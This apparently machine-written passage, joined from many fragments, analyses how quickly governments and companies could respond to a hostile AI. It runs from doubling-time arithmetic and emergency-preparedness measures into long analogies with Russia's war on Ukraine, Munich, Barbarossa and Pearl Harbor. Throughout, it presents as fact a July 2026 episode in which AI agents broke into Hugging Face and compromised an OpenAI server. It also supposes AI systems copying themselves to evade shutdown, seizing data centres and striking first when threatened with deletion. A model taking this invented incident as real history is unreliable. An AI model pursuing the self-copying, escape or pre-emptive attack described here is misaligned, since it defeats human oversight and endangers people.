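Construction might also slow the improvement of AI itself, as Dean argued about data centres. The speed-up at Anthropic weakens this argument somewhat, because METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause it. But computing power still grew, and critics quoted by Mother Jones note that recent gains came with huge amounts of money and computing power that may not keep coming. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it isn't confident about this because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the investigation.

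### Defenders have AI too

How capable an AI must be to win depends on the opposition it faces. If better AI also strengthens people's defences, the attacker's capabilities have to grow faster than those defences.

Suppose attackers' capability doubles every four months and defenders' every six. The attackers' advantage then doubles every 1/(1/4 − 1/6) = 12 months. If that advantage has to grow 16-fold, the window is 48 months instead of 16, and even the 18-month law is in time. If defenders improve as fast as attackers, the window never closes. If defenders are so slow to adopt new tools that their capability doubles only once a year, the window shrinks to 24 months.

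In July, Hugging Face used AI to analyse its records in hours instead of days. thezvi's *AI #197* reports a larger example from December 2026, when US government agencies and eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in codebreaking. The defenders knew about the danger early and publicly agreed on what to do. thezvi also concludes from this that AI will gain abilities nobody had thought to list, which makes it harder to prepare a defence in advance.

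Finding a weakness is often much quicker than fixing it everywhere, because thousands of organisations each have to install the patch and an attacker needs only one unprotected computer. Bengio and colleagues say research is still needed on faster patching and on AI tools that help defenders more than attackers.

If the defenders' AI is a copy of the hostile one, or comes from the same training, it may also not be on their side. Companies already use AI to supervise other AI, and the July investigators relied on a model that had taken part in the attack. The calculation with two doubling times works only if defenders can trust their own AI.

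### Switching the systems off first

An emergency shutdown can be much quicker than legislation. Hugging Face shut the agents out within two days of the break-in. OpenAI took its compromised server offline a week earlier.

A halt to AI development would also extend the time available to respond. Suppose K is 16 and capability doubles every two months, so the window is eight months. An order to halt takes effect after three and a half months, when 1.75 of the four doublings have happened. If it stops all further progress, the remaining 2.25 doublings don't happen until the halt ends, and lawmakers can take their 18 months.

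An order that only slows development may not leave enough time for the law, which needs 19.5 months including detection and attribution. If the order lengthened the doubling time from two months to four, those 2.25 doublings would take nine months, and the window would close after 12.5 months, seven months before the law arrived. If it lengthened the doubling time to eight months, they would take 18 months, and the window would close after 21.5 months, two months after the law arrived.

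So the first response can be partial, but it has to be quick, cover every developer close to the frontier, and last until the slower measures are ready. OpenAI's first response in July lasted only two days before the company resumed the tests.

Stopping one company wouldn't gain much time either. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models anyone can download are 3 to 12 months behind the best private ones. If the leading companies stopped and everyone else carried on, downloadable models might reach the same level within a year, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copies. An AI that had already copied itself to other computers would be equally hard to switch off.

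thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano wants companies to pause now, until alignment and security are in much better shape. Someone who thinks K might be close to 1 has good reason to agree, because no response that waits for an attack would then be fast enough.

### What would shorten the response

Governments and companies can't do much about K after an attack, but they can shorten R by preparing beforehand. Some of these preparations exist, and many are still proposals.

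| Measure | What it speeds up | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports within 15 days, under California's SB 53 | Telling the government | In force since January 2026 |
| Incident reports within 72 hours, under New York's RAISE Act | Telling the government | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Outside evaluators working inside AI companies | Detection and attribution | Voluntary, at Anthropic and to some extent OpenAI |
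| Danger thresholds in companies' own safety policies | Decision | In use, but companies judge when they have crossed them |
| Government triggers tied to a ready-made plan | Decision | Proposed |
| A government power to block dangerous models | Execution | Proposed in bills before Congress |
| A government hotline and response unit for AI emergencies | Every stage | Proposed |

The reporting deadlines are the most definite of these measures, and probably the least important for speed. A 72-hour deadline is 12 days shorter than a 15-day one, and if capability doubles every four months, 12 days is about a tenth of a doubling. In July, OpenAI admitted its part a day after it found the link, well within either deadline. The damaging delay came earlier, when staff let the test continue after the alert of 27 June. A reporting rule helps prevent that kind of delay only if it covers events that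 don't yet look serious and the people on call recognise them.

Reporting deadlines do matter when a company would rather keep quiet. Without them, it could hide an attack for months, which would use up most of the time in the shorter windows in the table.

Outside evaluators might notice the earlier signs. Anthropic has promised six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has announced that it will let some evaluators work inside the company. But both arrangements depend on the companies' permission. Nuclear plants have resident government inspectors, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) proposes the same for AI companies whose systems affect national security.

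Agreed triggers are meant to save weeks of argument about whether a situation is an emergency, but their record so far is mixed. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR published this on 5 November, nearly four months later. At recent rates, assessing whether the models had crossed the threshold took about one doubling.

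Measurement takes time even when nobody disagrees. METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a single model's time horizon, and it doesn't have the staff to test every model. A trigger that depends on careful measurement will therefore always be somewhat late, so it should be set well below the level that people fear.

Wasil and colleagues wanted the government to tie its triggers to written plans, so that officials would know beforehand who does what. To test how well prepared the United States was, they imagined a company whose AI already speeds up research two or three times, and whose next model speeds it up ten times. The company worries that a rival will get ahead, so it uses the new model for its own research despite alarming test results. Some frightened employees would tell the government, but they don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously.

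METR's estimate for Anthropic matches an early point in that story, though it measures progress on well-specified tasks rather than the speed of research as a whole. A hotline staffed by people who could understand their reports would be a cheap way to help such employees. It could also give the government a warning before any attack, when the time to respond had not yet started to run out.

Wasil and colleagues also proposed regular drills, because a plan may fail for reasons nobody notices on paper. A drill could show, for example, whether officials can reach the right engineer on a Saturday, and whether the company can stop its agents without also shutting down a hospital's software. It could also show whether the order to halt would reach agents running on computers the company doesn't own.

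## Russia's war on Ukraine, 2014 to 2022: a small attack first, an invasion later

Wars show what governments have actually done after a warning, not just what they planned or rehearsed. Ukraine is an especially useful case because Russia attacked it twice. In 2014 Russia took Crimea and backed an armed revolt in eastern Ukraine. In 2022 it sent an army to capture Kyiv.

### Who has compared this war with a hostile AI

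It is hard to find anyone who has argued the comparison with Ukraine in detail, though it seems an obvious one. Rosenberg and colleagues' study has an appendix on the main areas of disagreement, including whether people would respond adequately to dangerous AI. The appendix uses the Cuban missile crisis, the spread of nuclear weapons and climate change as historical examples, but doesn't mention Ukraine.

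*Predicting a global catastrophe* (RomanS, 2022), written six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, treats the invasion as a model of how governments, pundits, prediction markets and ordinary people would predict an imminent global catastrophe. It covers the last few weeks of warning but not the eight years before them. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* mentions the invasion in a warning about AI, but the danger it describes is that national leaders will expect AI to bring them a quick victory. Goldstein's *Will AI and humanity go to war* applies the theory of war to AI, with examples such as Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

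In this comparison, Russia stands for the hostile AI, Ukraine for the people it attacks first, and Ukraine's Western supporters for everyone else. Crimea is the early attack, and the march on Kyiv is the attempt to win outright. A hopeful person would conclude that a limited attack gives the victim time to prepare and survive, while a worried person would conclude that most governments do too little after the first attack and then don't believe warnings of a second.

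### Crimea and Donbas, 2014

In February 2014, protests drove Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, out of Kyiv. On 27 February, soldiers in green uniforms without badges seized the parliament building in Crimea, and others soon surrounded Ukrainian bases there. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said in early March that the soldiers were local self-defence forces, but admitted in April that Russian troops had been involved. By then Russia had annexed Crimea under a treaty Putin signed on 18 March, 19 days after the soldiers seized the parliament.

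Ukraine could hardly have fought back. Its acting defence minister, Ihor Tenyukh, reported in March 2014 that only about 6,000 of its 41,000 ground troops were ready for combat.

In April armed groups, some of them led by Russian citizens, took over towns in Donbas, the industrial region in the east. Ukrainian forces regained much of the ground over the summer, but in August regular Russian troops crossed the border and helped defeat them at Ilovaisk. Russia denied sending these troops too.

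Most governments weren't fooled for long. On 27 March the United Nations General Assembly declared Crimea's referendum on joining Russia invalid, by 100 votes to 11 with 58 abstentions. Proof to the standard of a criminal investigation took much longer. A missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Donbas on 17 July 2014, killing all 298 people on board, and the international investigators announced only in May 2018 that the launcher had come from a Russian army brigade.

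The first response was cautious. The other members of the G8, a club of large economies, suspended Russia, and Western governments banned certain officials from travelling and froze their assets. After the airliner was shot down, the United States and the European Union also restricted long-term lending to Russian state banks and exports of oil technology and arms to Russia. The International Monetary Fund estimated that sanctions and Russia's counter-sanctions might initially reduce Russian output by 1 to 1.5%, a real loss but far too small to make Russia give Crimea back.

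France and Germany helped negotiate two ceasefires in Minsk, in September 2014 and February 2015. The second required both sides to pull back heavy weapons and promised Donbas a special legal status and local elections. Ukraine would regain full control of its border only after the elections. Ukrainian leaders wanted security and control of the border before the political steps, while Russia insisted on the opposite order, so neither side carried out the whole agreement.

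The fighting became less intense but continued. The United Nations human rights office estimated that 14,200 to 14,400 people had died in the conflict by the end of 2021, including at least 3,404 civilians. Angela Merkel, who had negotiated the agreements as Germany's chancellor, said in 2022 that they had been an attempt to give Ukraine time, and that Ukraine had used it to become stronger.

### What Ukraine and its supporters did with eight years

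Ukraine rebuilt its army, though poverty limited the pace. The table's troop numbers for 2014 and 2021 come from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, and its spending figures are based on those of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Ukraine's defence minister gave the troop figure for 2022.

| | 2014 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active armed forces | about 130,000 | about 197,000 | about 700,000 by July |
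| Military spending | roughly $3.4 billion at 2021 prices | $5.9 billion | $44 billion |

Between the annexation of Crimea and 2021, Ukraine increased its number of troops by about half and its military spending by 72% after inflation. Russia still spent $65.9 billion on its military in 2021, 11 times as much as Ukraine.

The totals understate how much the army improved. Years of fighting in Donbas had given Ukraine many experienced soldiers and reservists. Canada trained about 33,000 members of Ukraine's security forces and Britain about 22,000, though some people may have taken both countries' courses. The United States ran another training mission at Yavoriv in western Ukraine. In January 2022, weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine gave its volunteer local defence units a new legal basis.

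Ukraine's supporters were slower to send weapons. The Obama administration supplied radars, vehicles and other equipment but refused to send anti-tank missiles, partly because it feared provoking Russia. The Trump administration reversed this, and in March 2018, four years after Russia seized Crimea, it approved the sale of 210 Javelin missiles and 37 launchers.

The United States gave Ukraine about $2.8 billion in military aid between the 2014 attack and the 2022 invasion, or roughly $350 million a year. From the invasion to January 2025, it gave about $67 billion, or about $23 billion a year, which is more than 60 times the earlier rate.

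European governments meanwhile became more exposed to Russia. In 2015 companies from Russia and western Europe agreed to build Nord Stream 2, a second pair of gas pipelines under the Baltic Sea to Germany. By 2021 Russia supplied about 45% of the European Union's gas imports, according to the International Energy Agency. NATO, the Western military alliance, put small multinational forces in Poland and the Baltic states in 2017, but Ukraine wasn't a member and got no promise of protection. Ukraine's supporters had learned that Russia might attack its neighbours, but many acted as though Russia's next target would be another country or the attack would be small.

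### Two build-ups in one year

In spring 2021 Russia moved more than 100,000 troops close to Ukraine and into Crimea. Western governments and the Ukrainian army saw them. On 22 April Russia's defence minister announced that the troops had finished their exercise and would go home. Many did, but they left much of their equipment near the border.

The spring build-up was a warning, but it also made the next build-up easier to dismiss, because people who had watched one large force assemble and leave could reasonably expect another to do the same. In July Putin published a long essay arguing that Russians and Ukrainians were one people and that Ukraine could be truly sovereign only in partnership with Russia. Readers could take the essay as a statement of intent or as more of the usual pressure.

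Russian troops began to gather again in the autumn. This time American intelligence agencies had information about Russia's plans as well as its troop movements. At the start of November, President Biden sent CIA director William Burns to Moscow to say that the United States knew what Russia was preparing. American officials also briefed NATO allies that month.

The American and British governments then took the unusual step of publishing much of what they knew, hoping to deter Russia or at least discredit its excuses for invading.

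| Date | What officials made public | Days before the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 December 2021 | The United States expects an offensive as soon as early 2022, with up to 175,000 troops | 83 |
| 22 January 2022 | Britain says that Russia is considering whom to install as leader in Kyiv, and names a candidate | 33 |
| 3 February | The United States says that Russia plans to fake a Ukrainian attack, perhaps on video, as a pretext | 21 |
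| 11 February | The United States says an invasion could start before the Winter Olympics end on 20 February | 13 |
| 18 February | Biden says that Putin has decided to invade and will attack Kyiv; another official puts Russia's forces at 169,000 to 190,000 | 6 |

These warnings were right about the rough size of the force, the target and the political aim. The date was a little early. Some newspapers reported 16 February as the likely day, eight days before the invasion began, and Russian officials mocked the forecast when nothing happened that day.

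### Who believed it

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, complained to foreign journalists on 28 January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic and hurting the economy. Earlier that week the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, had said that Russia hadn't formed the strike force it would need to attack the next day. Ukraine's leaders had lived beside a hostile army for eight years, and they thought any new attack would probably come mainly in Donbas.

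French intelligence saw the same troops as the Americans but reached a different conclusion. General Thierry Burkhard, head of the French armed forces, said in March 2022 that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. Germany's foreign intelligence chief, Bruno Kahl, was in Kyiv on the morning of the invasion and had to leave by road.

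The French were right that an invasion would bring Russia heavy losses, but they wrongly assumed that Putin had made the same calculation. Analysts who predict only sensible attacks will miss foolish ones, so a hostile AI that misjudges its strength might surprise them too.

The evidence was also ambiguous, because Russia would have had to gather troops at the border whether it meant to invade Ukraine or only to frighten it. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that Russia means to invade, and thinks that a bluffing Russia would assemble a force this large 40% of the time. Seeing the force raises the chance of invasion to 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.40), or about 22%. In late January, Reuters reported that Russia was moving blood supplies to the front. If a bluffer would do that only 20% of the time, the chance rises to about 58%. These percentages are invented, but they show how two careful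 people could disagree about the same evidence if one started with a much lower estimate. They also show why information about Putin's decision was more useful than another satellite photograph.

Forecasters did somewhat better than many officials. *Predicting a global catastrophe* reports that the community forecast of an invasion on Metaculus, a prediction website, passed 50% on 18 January, 37 days before the invasion, and 75% on 19 February, five days before it. RomanS had the impression that most pundits got it wrong. However, someone who gave a 40% chance of invasion had not really failed, since a 40% chance of war is enough reason to leave a city or fuel the tanks.

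The 2022 invasion surprised even investors, who had money at stake. Russia's main share index lost about a third of its value on the day it began. Some investors may have expected a war, but only in Donbas.

### What people did with the last few weeks

Zelensky explained his public calm in an interview with the *Washington Post* that August. He said that openly preparing the population would have cost Ukraine $7 billion a month from the previous October, and he thought people would have fled, leaving the country easier to capture. Anyone deciding whether to shut down a widely used AI system after an ambiguous warning would face a similar choice, because a shutdown would certainly do immediate harm, while the danger might not be real.

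The army prepared more than the politicians' statements suggested. Commanders moved aircraft and air defences away from their usual bases shortly before the attack, so many of the first Russian missiles hit empty sites. The American government had told Zelensky in January that Russia planned to seize Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv, and fly in troops. Ukraine declared a state of emergency and began calling up reservists only in the last two days before the invasion.

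Foreign help in those weeks was uneven. Britain flew in about 2,000 short-range anti-tank missiles in January, and the Baltic states sent American-made missiles from their own stocks. Germany refused to let Estonia pass on howitzers that once belonged to East Germany, and offered 5,000 helmets. Two days after the invasion, it agreed to supply 1,000 anti-tank weapons and 500 anti-aircraft missiles, so a lack of stock can't explain its earlier refusal.

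Western leaders threatened severe sanctions, and Biden had said in December that sending American troops to defend Ukraine was "not on the table". The threat didn't deter Putin. Outsiders can't tell whether he doubted that governments which had responded so mildly in 2014 would follow through, or thought that a quick victory was worth the sanctions.

### The invasion and the defence of Kyiv

Russia invaded on 24 February 2022 from the north, east and south. Researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, later found from captured documents and interviews that Russian planners had expected the main operation to take about ten days. North of Kyiv, Russian troops outnumbered the defenders by about 12 to 1, because Ukraine had kept many of its best units in the east.

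The plan failed early. Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel by helicopter, but Ukrainian forces attacked them and shelled the runway, so the large transport planes couldn't bring in reinforcements. Long columns of vehicles then got stuck on the roads to Kyiv, where artillery and small groups with anti-tank missiles could hit them. By the first week of April, Russia had withdrawn from the area around the city.

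In the south, troops from Crimea advanced quickly across bridges that Ukrainian forces hadn't destroyed, and they captured the regional capital, Kherson, within a week. So after the same eight years of warning, Ukraine defended one area successfully and another very poorly. Russia took and kept much more land than it had seized in 2014. The United Nations had verified more than 12,000 civilian deaths by the end of 2024, and the true number is certainly higher.

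American officials had predicted the attack but wrongly expected Ukraine to lose. Reports from early February 2022 said that General Mark Milley, the top American officer, had told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. This error mattered because governments are less willing to give valuable weapons to an army they expect to collapse.

Within about a week of the 2022 invasion, Western governments had frozen roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves and cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Germany had halted the approval of the Nord Stream 2 gas pipeline two days before the invasion, after Putin recognised the occupied parts of Donbas as independent states. But the European Union did not ban most seaborne Russian crude oil until December 2022, because member states needed time to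 find other suppliers, a delay they could have shortened by preparing during the eight years after Russia's first attack in 2014.

### Heavier weapons, one type at a time

After the invasion nobody could say that the danger was unclear. Even so, Ukraine's supporters released heavier weapons in small steps.

| Weapon | Decision to supply or allow it | Arrival or first use | Months from invasion to arrival or use |
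|---|---|---|---|
| HIMARS rocket launchers | June 2022 | June 2022 | 4 |
| Leopard 2 tanks | January 2023 | March 2023 | 13 |
| Patriot air defence | December 2022 | April 2023 | 14 |
| ATACMS longer-range missiles | September 2023 | October 2023 | 20 |
| F-16 fighter aircraft | August 2023 | about August 2024 | 29 |
| ATACMS fired into Russia | November 2024 | November 2024 | 33 |

The delays had different causes. The decision to send German tanks took 11 months, and the tanks arrived two months later. Approval for fighter aircraft took 18 months, and training and preparation took another year. An earlier decision would have brought the tanks sooner, but pilots would still have had to learn to fly the aircraft.

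Governments armed Ukraine slowly in large part because they feared nuclear war. Metaculus' *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* reports that this danger became an important concern for policy-makers as soon as the invasion began, and that Metaculus recruited a team of professional forecasters to estimate it. Governments could send one new weapon and watch how Russia reacted before considering the next. Critics replied that the delay also gave Russia time to adapt. For example, Russia moved ammunition depots out of range after the rocket launchers arrived.

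Russia didn't use nuclear weapons after any of these steps. Perhaps the governments could safely have moved faster, or perhaps moving slowly prevented a nuclear attack; the record doesn't show which. But each delay would do more harm against an opponent that was improving as quickly as AI. The 11 months before the decision on tanks would allow nearly three doublings at a rate of one every four months.

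### What each side of the AI dispute can use

The defense of Kyiv is a good argument for expecting a usable warning. The 2014 attack took a small part of Ukraine and left the rest with a reason to rearm. The army had about 6,000 combat-ready ground troops in March 2014, and eight years later it defended the capital. Its preparation was imperfect and not everyone believed the last warning, but enough people had prepared for some kind of attack, for long enough, that the army could cope with one its leaders hadn't quite expected.

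This suggests *strategic warning* can be more useful than *tactical warning*. Ukraine gained more from eight years of training than from the 83 days after the American announcement in December 2021. If the slow work of securing computers and training people would help against many possible AI attacks, a government waiting for proof of an attack next month may have the wrong priority.

The worried side can point to how Western governments responded. They knew who had attacked in 2014, and most of them condemned it. They then sent modest aid, imposed sanctions that Russia could withstand, and bought more Russian gas. They responded seriously only after the second attack, in 2022. If a hostile AI's second attack succeeded, a response that late would be useless.

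Deterrence also failed. Governments publicly described Russia's plan in more detail than they had before any other modern war, and Russia carried it out anyway. In the terms of the AI dispute, Ukraine had a partly usable warning, which saved the state but didn't prevent the invasion. Whether that would count as success against an AI depends on what the AI does after a partial victory. Ukraine could lose a fifth of its land and keep fighting from the rest, but people might not be able to keep fighting an AI if they first lost control of their computers and communications.

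A more awkward problem for both sides is that the 2014 attack wasn't weak. Compared with Ukraine, Russia was probably stronger in 2014 than in 2022, and it lost very little in taking Crimea. It limited its attack because it wanted only limited gains at the time, or because it thought that taking more would do it too much harm. So the case shows what can happen after an early attack, whatever the reason for it, but not that an attacker too weak to win will strike anyway.

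Russia kept Crimea after seizing it in 2014, used it as a base for the 2022 invasion, and learned that its opponents would tolerate a good deal. The closest AI equivalent would be a system that seizes something valuable, such as a large data centre, and keeps it because nobody thinks it is worth a fight. People who discuss warning shots usually assume instead that humans defeat the first attack.

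### Where the comparison breaks down

Russia's military spending fell after 2016 and by 2021 had risen for only three years in a row, so Ukraine could reduce the gap by growing at a rate that would look tiny in AI research. An AI whose strength doubled every four months would double 24 times in the same eight years.

Goldstein's paper *Will AI and humanity go to war* cites research by the political scientist Jack Levy on why fast shifts in power are dangerous. Such shifts leave the side losing ground less time to build up its own strength, find allies or reach a settlement. Ukraine tried all three after 2014, through its new army, Western training and the Minsk agreements, and each took years. Humanity may not have that long if an AI gains power quickly. This strongly favours the worried side of the debate, unless people also use AI to improve their defences at a similar pace.

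In 2014 Russia was a long-established state with an army and a known leader, and even its unmarked soldiers fooled few governments for more than a few days. An AI attacker may be much harder to identify. Its preparations might consist of stolen passwords and copied files, which, unlike tanks in a field, don't show up in satellite photographs. This difference also supports the worry that small early attacks by an AI wouldn't give a usable warning.

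The Americans correctly predicted the 2022 invasion, although no Western agency could look inside Putin's mind, run the same decision a thousand times, or read a complete record of what Russian generals had said to one another. An AI developer has a large advantage here, because it can do something like this with its own AI as long as it still controls the system and keeps the records.

Russia attacked Kyiv because its leaders badly underestimated the resistance they would face. Brookings suggests that the easy success in Crimea may have misled Putin into expecting another one. If so, the first attack both warned Ukraine and made Russia overconfident, which is close to the best outcome a defender could hope for.

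Russia's planners also had ample opportunity to judge Ukraine correctly. Russia had fought Ukrainian forces for years, shared a language with much of the population and had many agents in the country. An AI would have none of this experience, so even a clever one could make the same kind of mistake, and its mistake would be easier to understand.

In the 2023 forecasting study, the sceptic Kim made a related argument that a very powerful AI has little need to destroy people, while a weaker one has more need but less chance of succeeding. Kim therefore expected attempts at extermination to fail fairly often, as Rosenberg and colleagues record. Pascal, one of the worried participants, expected an AI that could kill most of humanity to be clever enough to wait until it was certain of killing everyone. Putin's decision to attack without waiting for certainty modestly supports Kim, because it shows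 that an experienced and well-informed attacker can be reckless. But it is weak evidence of how often a very different kind of attacker would be.

Russia judged its small attack in 2014 well and made its great error in the 2022 invasion. That error gives the hopeful side a reason to think that people might survive a full attack by a hostile AI, but it doesn't suggest that a failed attack would come first.

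Ukraine had outside help from countries whose combined economies were many times the size of Russia's and whose weapons factories Russia didn't attack. If a hostile AI attacked all of humanity at once, there would be nobody outside the war to send weapons. This seems to favour the worried side, but an AI might well attack one company or country first. The others could then help, as could AI systems that people still trusted. They might not help quickly, though, because in 2014 the people who weren't under attack mostly had other priorities.

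**Limits on the fighting.** After the 2022 invasion, NATO didn't send its armies to fight, and Russia didn't bomb the depots in Poland through which weapons reached Ukraine. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that enemies can settle on such limits without a formal agreement if a border or a kind of weapon gives them an obvious place to stop. Goldstein doubts that humans and AIs would find many of them, because an AI may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own. Without such limits, people losing to an AI might have no safe rear area in which to recover. But worry about crossing these limits also slowed help to Ukraine.

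If people catch a weak AI in an attack and it hasn't copied itself elsewhere, they can shut it down and stop its developer from building another one like it. Ukraine had no such way to remove the threat from Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014. This difference is the strongest one in favour of the hopeful side, because people could respond completely to the AI's first attack.

Russia's nuclear weapons also make the record of 2014 harder to apply to AI. Governments might be more willing to stop an AI than to confront a nuclear power, because the risk would be much lower. But buying less Russian gas was also much less risky than a war, and European governments mostly didn't do it. They would have had to pay higher energy prices immediately to reduce a danger that many of them thought was remote. A government deciding whether to halt profitable AI development after a small attack would face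 the same kind of cost.

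## Other wars and crises that came with or without warning

Anyone who prepares for a hostile AI by studying only the war in Ukraine might learn the wrong lesson. The table compares five older cases on the same five questions: whether a smaller move came first, how long the warning was, whether leaders believed it, what they did about it, and whether that was enough.

| Case | Smaller move beforehand | Length of warning | Did leaders believe it? | What they did | Was it enough? |
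|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks Poland, 1 September 1939 | Rhineland (1936), Austria and part of Czechoslovakia (1938), Prague (March 1939) | 42 months from the Rhineland, 170 days from Prague | Many did only after Prague | Britain and France rearmed, gave way at Munich, then promised to defend Poland | Not for Poland, but it helped Britain in 1940 |
| Germany attacks the Soviet Union, 22 June 1941 | None against the Soviet Union itself | 175 days from the first report of Hitler's order | Stalin did not | Called up some reservists, but told troops to avoid provoking Germany | No, though the country survived |
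| Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, 7 December 1941 | Conquests in China and Indochina | 10 days from the official war warning | Yes, but they expected the attack elsewhere | Guarded against sabotage | No, though the United States won the war |
| Soviet missiles in Cuba, October 1962 | Arms shipments that summer | About 12 days before all the medium-range launchers were ready | Yes | Blockaded Cuba and struck a bargain | Yes |
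| Egypt and Syria attack Israel, 6 October 1973 | Fighting along the Suez Canal until 1970 | 11 days from a king's warning, 10 hours from a spy's | Only on the last day | Sent some tanks early and called up the reserves that morning | Partly |

These cases are famous, four of them because they went badly for somebody, so they can't show how often warnings fail. The last column is also rough, because most of these warnings fall somewhere between success and failure. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, objects to sorting warnings into just those two groups.

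### Germany takes one slice at a time

The treaty that Germany signed after the First World War barred its troops from the Rhineland, the part of Germany nearest France. Hitler sent soldiers in on 7 March 1936. They were supposed to fall back if the French army marched, but French commanders overestimated the number of German troops and did not advance. Many people in Britain thought the Germans were only moving into their own territory.

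Germany took Austria next. Austrian Nazis had tried to seize power in July 1934 and murdered the chancellor, but the government put the revolt down and Italy moved troops to the border to warn Germany off. By March 1938 Italy was friendly with Germany, and the German army marched in unopposed. That September, Britain, France and Italy let Hitler take the Sudetenland, the mostly German-speaking edge of Czechoslovakia, which also contained its border fortifications. On 15 March 1939 he occupied Prague, where he could no longer claim to be uniting Germans. Sixteen days later Britain promised to defend Poland.

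Schelling called this way of expanding "salami tactics", because each slice is too thin to justify a war. He compared it to a child told to stay out of the water, who sits on the bank with both feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, without ever taking a step that clearly breaks the rule.

A toy example shows why sensible leaders give way to an attacker who takes a little at a time. Suppose the defender would lose 30 by going to war, and the attacker might take up to five slices worth 10 each. If there is a one-in-four chance that the attacker wants all five, and otherwise it will stop after one, giving way means an average loss of 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20. That is less than the loss from fighting, so the defender gives way. By the time three slices have gone, the attacker's aims are obvious, but the two that remain are worth only 20, so fighting is still the worse choice unless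 it would also win back what the defender has lost.

Taking territory in stages also made Germany stronger, as in Fearon's model of gradual concessions. Germany gained Austria's gold and Czechoslovakia's tanks, and used some of the tanks against Poland.

Britain used the time to more than double its military spending between 1935 and 1938, and to begin building the radar stations and modern fighters that defended it in 1940. Poland gained much less. At the end of August 1939 it postponed its general mobilisation by a day because British and French diplomats feared that mobilising would provoke Germany. Germany and the Soviet Union then overran Poland in about five weeks. So Germany's early moves gave a far more useful warning to a country it would attack later than to the one it attacked next.

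People would face the same difficulty with an AI that took over a little more computing power or authority each month. OpenAI's staff faced a version of it in June 2026, when they let the test continue after an alert.

### Stalin explains the signs away

Hitler signed the order to prepare an invasion of the Soviet Union on 18 December 1940, sixteen months after the two countries had agreed not to attack each other. Soviet military intelligence in Berlin reported the order before the end of the month. Soviet spies and the British and American governments sent further warnings while about three million German soldiers gathered near the border.

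According to *Strategic Surprise* (Gat, 2024), Stalin thought the German soldiers were there partly to put pressure on him in a dispute over eastern Europe and partly to guard against a Soviet attack. He increased deliveries of raw materials to Germany and banned patrols across the border. *Surprise Attack* (Betts, 1982) says he believed he could avert a German attack by avoiding defensive measures that looked "provocative".

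Stalin's reluctance to mobilise was less foolish than it looks now. He had killed or imprisoned many of his best officers in 1937 and 1938, and the army needed time to recover. If war was avoidable in 1941, a panicky mobilisation might have provoked it before the army was ready. But the army's weakness also gave Germany a reason to attack soon. War on the Rocks uses the German invasion to illustrate the belief that a quick, decisive victory is possible within a short window of opportunity.

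Stalin also distrusted those who warned him, including Britain, which was fighting Germany alone and would have gained a great deal from a war between Germany and the Soviet Union. Warnings from AI companies can raise a similar suspicion, as OpenAI's announcement did in July 2026. A warning from someone with a motive to exaggerate is weaker evidence, but it may still be true.

The order to prepare for a possible attack went out shortly after midnight on 22 June, about three hours before the Germans opened fire, and many units never received it. The Soviet air force lost around 1,200 aircraft that day. By December German troops were close to Moscow. The Soviet Union survived mainly because it had a huge population and plenty of land to retreat across, and its months of warning helped only a little.

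### Japan runs out of time

Japan was much weaker than the United States in 1941, and its leaders knew it. After Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina that July, the American government froze Japan's assets and cut off its oil. Japan had bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States and had enough in storage for roughly two years.

Japan's navy was also about to fall further behind the American fleet. Japanese planners put their fleet at about 70% of American strength in late 1941, and expected it to fall to 65% in 1942, 50% in 1943 and 30% in 1944 as new American ships came into service. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the attack on Pearl Harbor, had told the prime minister that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. Japan's leaders hoped that the Americans would accept a compromise peace before then.

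Japan attacked the United States in 1941 despite poor odds because it expected them to get worse if it waited. An AI that expected to lose ground by waiting might attack for the same reason. The American oil embargo was meant to restrain Japan but instead pushed it to attack before its oil ran out. Developers who announced that they would soon delete a suspect model might likewise push it to attack first.

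American codebreakers could read Japan's diplomatic messages, so they had a lot of evidence. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, who studied that evidence, distinguished *signals*, which pointed to the coming attack, from *noise*, the much larger amount of evidence that was irrelevant or misleading. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. The request looked like planning for a bombing raid after the attack, but it was hard to pick out beforehand because Tokyo was also asking about ships in Panama, Manila and ports on the American west coast.

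Even good analysts struggle when signals are rare. Suppose 20 reports out of 5,000 are signals, and an analyst correctly flags 90% of them but also flags 5% of the noise. The analyst will have flagged 18 signals and 249 false alarms, so only about 7% of the flagged reports are signals. A company that watches thousands of AI agents for signs of hostility has the same problem.

On 27 November 1941, Washington sent its Pacific commanders a message labelled a war warning. It listed the Philippines, Thailand, Malaya and Borneo as likely targets. The army commander in Hawaii worried mostly about sabotage, so he had his aircraft parked close together to make them easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack on Pearl Harbor, two radar operators detected the Japanese planes 53 minutes before the first bombs fell. The officer they telephoned was expecting American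 bombers from California and told them not to worry. The attack killed about 2,400 Americans.

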